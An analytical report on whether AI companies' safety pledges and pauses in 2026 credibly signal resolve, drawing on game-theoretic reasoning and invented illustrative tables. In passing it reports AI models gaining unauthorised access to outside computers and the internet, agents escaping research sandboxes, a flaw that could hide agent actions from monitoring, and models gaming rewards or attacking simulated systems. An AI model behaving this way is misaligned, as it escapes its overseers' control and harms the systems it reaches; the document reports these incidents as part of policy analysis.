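A pledge binds the sender only if observers can tell when the sender has broken it. Vague wording therefore weakens a pledge, even one that sounds strict. xAI's numerical limit was clearer than the other pledges, but the company could still dispute which models it covered.

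These cases do not show how often companies keep their promises, because the Midas Project looks for violations and does not count kept promises. Three broken promises out of ten would be an alarming record, but three out of a hundred would be a fairly good one. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher also cites, found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and listed four shortfalls, including a set of tests it finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests were worse. That may be true, but a company that can relax a rule after missing it gives observers little reason to rely on the rule.

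### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. ASL-3 includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

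Anthropic's safety pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Under the second version, it might do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

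Many people still thought Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

The policy did affect the company's behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model was too weak to help with biological weapons, so it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place. Karnofsky believes its models would be easier to trick into giving such help without something like the policy. But that same month Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

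On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a risk report every three to six months, and maintain a public list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap. It promises to delay a model only in certain circumstances involving "highly capable" models, which could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

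| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
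| A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation, but the promise to delay does not cover it. A company would also lose the most by pausing in that situation, so one that kept all of these promises might never have to show that it would accept a large loss.

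### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The manufacturer in the pollution example had the same reason for not closing all its plants.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives two further reasons. One company alone may be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic had also expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, which would help it persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, tests of biological knowledge left it unable to argue convincingly that the risk was either low or high.

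Karnofsky adds that under the old promise, Anthropic would have to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not crossed it. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

If a promise takes effect when the sender reports bad news about itself, then the more the sender would lose by keeping the promise, the less observers can trust the report. For example, if a government promised to devalue its currency whenever its own statisticians found high unemployment, observers would have less reason to trust its unemployment figures.

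Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could show that a company was serious, but thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and encouraged its competitors. He compares the situation to a race in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw. A company that had fallen behind could seem to be asking others to stop because it was losing.

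Finally, Karnofsky doubts that any leading AI company would pause significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, both resolved and irresolute companies would abandon such a promise, so abandoning it would reveal nothing about a company's resolve. Treisman's state gave up its island for a similar reason. But several developers did pause some of their work later in 2026, so Karnofsky may have been too pessimistic about what companies will do alone.

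### The critics' case

By contrast, Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to solve the collective problem. Publishing a report that admits to unacceptable risk and then releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect.

They also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a dangerous model, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Even so, they side slightly with Anthropic. They had already doubted that it would pause, and they think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not carry out.

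The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, takes a harsher view. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute asks Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. It finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and reports its reviewers' view that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

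Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. One of the seven was Robert Trager, whose work on modest demands appears earlier in this report. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and the highest grade for a safety framework, a B−. The reviewers thus thought Anthropic was doing better than its rivals but not well enough, which is compatible with wanting it to restore the promise.

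The grades depend on the reviewers' standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers run and adapt their models themselves.

None of these critics sets out Fearon's conjecture, but the four premises behind it help show what they disagree about. Anthropic could have kept the fuller promise, and everyone knew this because it had already made it, so two of the premises are not in dispute. The dispute is over whether a resolved company would have kept the promise and whether anything other than low resolve could explain giving it up. A resolved company would have kept it only if pausing alone would have done some good, and Anthropic's explanation about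 its rivals is a possible reason unrelated to low resolve.

Anthropic's inclusion of an exception for reckless competitors in 2023, long before it needed an excuse, is some evidence that the explanation is genuine. The timing of the change is less reassuring. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. A model that crossed the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

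Another check is whether Anthropic made other sacrifices of similar size that would not help careless rivals. The risk reports and roadmap are useful but require a far smaller sacrifice than a pause. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. That makes it harder for the company to hide problems, but doesn't commit it to giving up much revenue.

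### A promise kept and a promise withdrawn

Anthropic hopes people will trust a modest promise it keeps more than an ambitious one it might break. Whether that trust is justified depends on how hard the modest promise is to keep.

Suppose half of all AI companies are resolved and half are not. They could promise to pause regardless of what their rivals do, to pause if their rivals do too, or to do something easy, such as publishing a report. The percentages below are invented.

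| What observers see | Resolved companies that do this | Irresolute companies that do this | Belief that the company is resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps an absolute promise to pause | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| It withdraws the absolute promise | 70% | 95% | 42% |
| Its rivals pause, and it keeps a conditional promise | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Its rivals pause, and it breaks the conditional promise | 10% | 60% | 14% |
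| It keeps an easy promise | 95% | 85% | 53% |

Keeping the absolute promise would be the best evidence of a company's resolve, but few companies keep it. Withdrawing it hurts a company's reputation for resolve only a little, because most resolved companies withdraw it too. Keeping the conditional promise is much stronger evidence than withdrawing the absolute one, because many irresolute companies would break it to move ahead while their rivals were stopped. But if the rivals never pause, the promise is never tested, and observers still think the company is as likely to be resolved as not.

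Withdrawing the absolute promise damages the promise's credibility more than the company's reputation for resolve. Observers who had counted on a pause now know not to expect one, however good the company's intentions. Masson and Drazen drew the same distinction between trusting a government and trusting it to maintain its exchange rate.

Unlike Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests, Anthropic's promise to delay has a condition that outsiders can't check. It applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and outsiders can't see what models its competitors are developing. Anthropic is open about having to use its judgement, but an irresolute company could always judge that its lead was too small to require a delay.

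The Future of Life Institute found similar weaknesses in the support that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed in 2026 for slowing or pausing AI development. The pause would happen only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all agreed to stop under terms that others could verify. Nobody had defined what would start or end the pause. A company gives up almost nothing by supporting a pause under conditions that may never arise.

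Some of Anthropic's smaller promises have now come due. By April 2026 it had met a roadmap goal of launching ambitious research projects on security. This goal is close to the bottom row of the table because it required only launching the projects. A second, harder goal was to develop a method of finding weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it succeeded in October.

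This is better evidence of effort than the launch of a project, although Anthropic itself judged the result. It is still weak evidence about a pause, because better filters make a model safer to sell, and a company that cared mainly about revenue might also have wanted them.

The promise to delay remains untested. Version 3.4 of the policy, dated July 2026, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In November Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive step and said it was not due to a safety or security risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also announced a fixed 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model to do research on future ones. This promise is clear because it specifies a number of days, but outsiders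 would need access to the company's records to check that it is being kept.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense in the same week that it withdrew its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that the department wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model and the company gave up its contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

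The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about half a per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The refusal put much more than that at stake, because the department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic would take a loss to keep those two limits. Unlike the promise to pause, the refusal was an action taken when the loss was imminent, and a company that did not care about the limits could have accepted the department's terms.

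Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is not evidence that it objects to military work in general. After an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. The institute's reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements" despite the refusal.

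The refusal is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation for dropping the pause. The Pentagon could turn to other AI companies, several of which wanted military work, so Anthropic could not prevent the uses it objected to by refusing alone. Its refusal was therefore pointless if a sacrifice is pointless whenever a rival will step in. Anthropic may have felt it should not take part in such uses even if it could not stop them. It may also have been willing to act alone when the loss was bearable, but not when it risked losing its place among the leading developers.

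On the second explanation, the two decisions are consistent. Suppose refusing the Pentagon put 2 per cent of a company's revenue at risk, and a long pause would cost it 60 per cent. A company willing to give up 5 per cent for safety would refuse the Pentagon and withdraw the promise to pause, and so would a company willing to give up 50 per cent. An observer who saw both decisions could tell that the company would sacrifice something but not everything, but not whether its limit was 5 per cent or 50. None of the sources draws this conclusion, which assumes that the company weighed both decisions on the same scale.

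A company may also recover some of what it sacrifices. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it has little choice. If refusing a contract attracts talented staff, the company loses less than the contract was worth, and a less resolved company might be willing to refuse it too.

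Observers could learn more from a sacrifice larger than a lost contract but smaller than an indefinite pause, particularly if the company's rivals were free to carry on.

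## Partial pauses and restricted releases of AI in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made several partial sacrifices in the second half of 2026. In July, both companies disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Each company then stopped some of its work.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI was preparing to release a model called Astra. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

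On 18 August it described a broader slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, and Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products did too.

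OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised processors, so this was a small sum for OpenAI.

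The new monitoring may turn out to be the larger sacrifice. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This is an instalment cost, which OpenAI will bear for as long as the monitoring runs.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It also reported that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Two days after publication, it released Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions, but OpenAI planned to give access to more people who defend computer systems. It warned other customers that its safety checks would sometimes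 interrupt legitimate work.

Later that month, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. This pause covered internal use of its frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

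The second incident suggests that the August repairs were inadequate. It is poor evidence about OpenAI's resolve, because a company may be willing to stop training and still fail to find every weakness before it starts again.

### What Anthropic stopped

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also stopped reinforcement learning for several weeks in its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments remained closed until staff could check them.

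The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, which covers the two companies' pauses, calls the pause in testing relatively minor and the pause in training plausibly much more expensive. It adds that neither company came close to the broad, lasting halt that campaigners want.

Two weeks earlier, on 14 August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this apparent refusal to pause with OpenAI's announcement. But if Anthropic's training pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August, it was probably under way when Axios made the comparison, and the companies' announcements were a poor guide to what they had stopped.

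Anthropic had also made sacrifices before the incidents. In February it threw away three days of training because a model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of those environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

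These earlier steps were not a response to a public scandal, so Anthropic had less to gain from being seen to take them. But it also had a commercial reason to repair the environments. In an experiment, it trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and the model became willing to attack simulated computer systems to complete its tasks. Customers would not want such a model even if they didn't care about the wider danger.

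### Would an irresolute company have done the same?

The table lists each step with a larger alternative and a selfish reason for choosing the smaller one. The reasons are inferences, and none of the companies has given them as its own.

| Step | Larger step available | Why an irresolute company might take the smaller one | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Stop all frontier training | To avoid another embarrassing break-in before selling shares to the public | Very little |
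| Delay to Astra's release | Hold the model back for several months | A faulty launch would drive customers away | The release date, but not the original plan |
| Limits on Astra's cybersecurity functions | Withhold the whole model | To avoid blame for crimes while selling everything else | Whether Astra refuses their requests |
| OpenAI's September pause | Wait for outsiders to approve the repairs | To protect its own systems | Very little |
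| Anthropic's training pause | Stop all reinforcement learning | Flawed environments teach models to cheat | Very little |

A pause after a public incident is weak evidence of resolve, because almost any company would want to prevent another. Suppose half of AI companies are resolved to put safety first, and that after a break-in 90 per cent of them and 70 per cent of the others pause some training. An observer who sees a pause should raise their estimate of the chance that the company is resolved from 50 to only 56 per cent. If 50 per cent of resolved companies and 10 per cent of the others would delay training for safety without an incident, such a delay should raise the estimate from 50 to 83 per cent.

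By this reasoning, how a company ends a pause can reveal more about its resolve than how it begins one. OpenAI restarted training in October after its own tests satisfied it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said on 22 October that they had not verified this. Waiting for them to do so would have delayed OpenAI further, and a company with less resolve would have been less willing to wait.

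The limits on Astra were the easiest step for outsiders to check, but they still let OpenAI earn money from the rest of the model. Anthropic had gone further with its Mythos model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei as writing that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI's smaller restriction could reflect lower resolve or greater confidence in its safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model.

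### Slowing down together

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in OpenAI's July incident, but more capable, could take over the whole internet.

He proposed three steps:

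1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes such a slowdown attractive, but it also makes supporting one weak evidence that a company is willing to sacrifice anything.

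A company can refuse to slow down alone and still want everyone to slow down together. The table gives invented payoffs for a company that is worried about the dangers of AI and one that is not.

| What happens | Worried company | Unworried company |
|---|---|---|
| Both it and its rival slow down | 6 | 3 |
| It continues while its rival slows down | 5 | 8 |
| Both continue | 2 | 5 |
| It slows down alone | 0 | 0 |

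If its rival will continue, the worried company continues too, because its payoff is 2 if it continues and 0 if it slows down alone. If its rival will slow down, it prefers to do the same. When it is unsure, it slows down only if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to join it.

The unworried company always does better by continuing, but it can make the same speech. A joint slowdown would leave it with 3 instead of 5. If the speech earns it goodwill worth 0.1, the company benefits as long as the speech raises the chance of a joint slowdown by less than 5 percentage points. So outsiders can't tell the two companies apart by what they say, or by the fact that neither slows down alone.

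Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes a harsher comparison, to a game in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The worried company would face this dilemma if continuing alone were worth 7 to it instead of 5. It would then take a law or an enforceable agreement to make the company keep its side of the bargain.

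Some observers had already made up their minds about Anthropic. When the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI down in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He thought Amodei's earlier writing showed that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

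Letting evaluators in is better evidence that a company is worried about AI than calling for others to slow down. Giving them access exposes the company's secrets and failures, and it makes a joint slowdown more likely by letting rivals check on one another. A company that wasn't worried would have reason to avoid both the exposure and the slowdown.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. His promise is weaker evidence of commitment than Amodei's, because refusing to match a rival's public offer would have looked bad. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public,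 according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. This shows some official support for his idea, but not whether officials thought Anthropic was sincere.

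Both companies have since given evaluators access, though on narrower terms than they promised. Mowshowitz calls the original commitments excellent but writes that evaluators do not have the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR reported in November that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Evaluations reassure outsiders less when evaluators can't describe the problems they find.

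### Signing a letter and leaving a job

Employees faced a similar choice between partial and fuller sacrifices. On 28 July, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to stop. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary".

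Signing the statement was unlikely to get most employees into trouble. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, Amodei signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have wanted privacy.

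The statement is better evidence of how common the concern was than of how much any signer would give up. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and wrote that it made him noticeably more hopeful, partly because so many people were willing to support it.

Resigning can be a much larger sacrifice. Suppose a researcher who is worried about AI leaves before his equity has vested, and so gives up shares he would have received by staying. The shares are a sunk cost, and someone only slightly worried would have a strong reason to wait for them. He may have other reasons for leaving, but few would require him to go before the shares vested.

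Colleagues who stayed were not necessarily less worried. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues sincerely believed AI could kill all humans, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026). A safety researcher who expects to be replaced by someone less careful might reasonably think leaving would make matters worse.

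But that reason is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job. Observers can look for a different sacrifice, as they can when a government says a larger deployment would backfire. An employee who needs to stay to have influence could still refuse to work on making models more capable, or criticise the company publicly when it breaks a promise.

### A delay that outsiders cannot see

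Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was a different kind of sacrifice because no incident had forced it. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and had paused the general release of new frontier models.

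Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date, so they cannot confirm the delay. In the earlier example, the chance that a company was resolute rose to 83 per cent after a delay without an incident. If another 30 per cent of irresolute companies would pass off an ordinary schedule slip as a safety measure, that chance falls to 56 per cent.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The legal risk makes the announcement more believable than an ordinary blog post, although the prospectus does not prove that safety was the only reason for the delay.

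The same post points out that Anthropic's products arrived on schedule, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, which the author takes as a sign that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. But investors had known about the delay for a month, so its cost should already have been reflected in the share price. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

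Anthropic's competitors did not stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan report that deserves some caution, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, the delay was riskier for Anthropic than a pause joined by its rivals would have been. The report also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who treated the call for restraint as a bid for advantage. He argued that Amodei's proposed laws would let established companies write the rules and shut others out.

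OpenAI published a statement on the same day as Amodei's essay. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same. The statement set no threshold, date or means of enforcement, so the promise is hard to break and is little evidence of what OpenAI would give up.

### When a small step lowered a critic's opinion

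Amodei also proposed legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Anthropic called this an experiment and a first small step, and said it might lengthen the wait.

Olle Häggström's reaction was close to what Fearon's conjecture predicts. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to about 50. After reading about the 14-day waits, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He calculated that even if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, the waits would add only 84 days.

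Häggström acknowledged that 84 days are better than none. But he thought less of the offer when he compared it with "the options at Amodei's disposal", which included waiting longer and giving up the project altogether. The small, concrete step left him with a lower opinion of Anthropic's willingness to slow down than the vaguer proposal had.

Here a partial commitment made an observer more doubtful, an effect rarely documented in the evidence on threats and troops. But this is only one case, and Häggström was already a critic. He also judged the 14-day wait without mentioning the six-week delay, which was a larger sacrifice. An observer who had expected nothing from Anthropic might have found the same announcement encouraging.

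Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei replies to such arguments that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

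They disagree about both the danger and the duty to act alone. If Amodei believes what he writes, even a resolved Anthropic would not stop, so its failure to stop doesn't reveal low resolve. But this explanation depends on his private beliefs, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice if safe development became impossible.

Anthropic has said it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would shrink its lead further as rivals released new models. Evaluators inside the company could confirm that the delay took place if Anthropic let them publish the dates.
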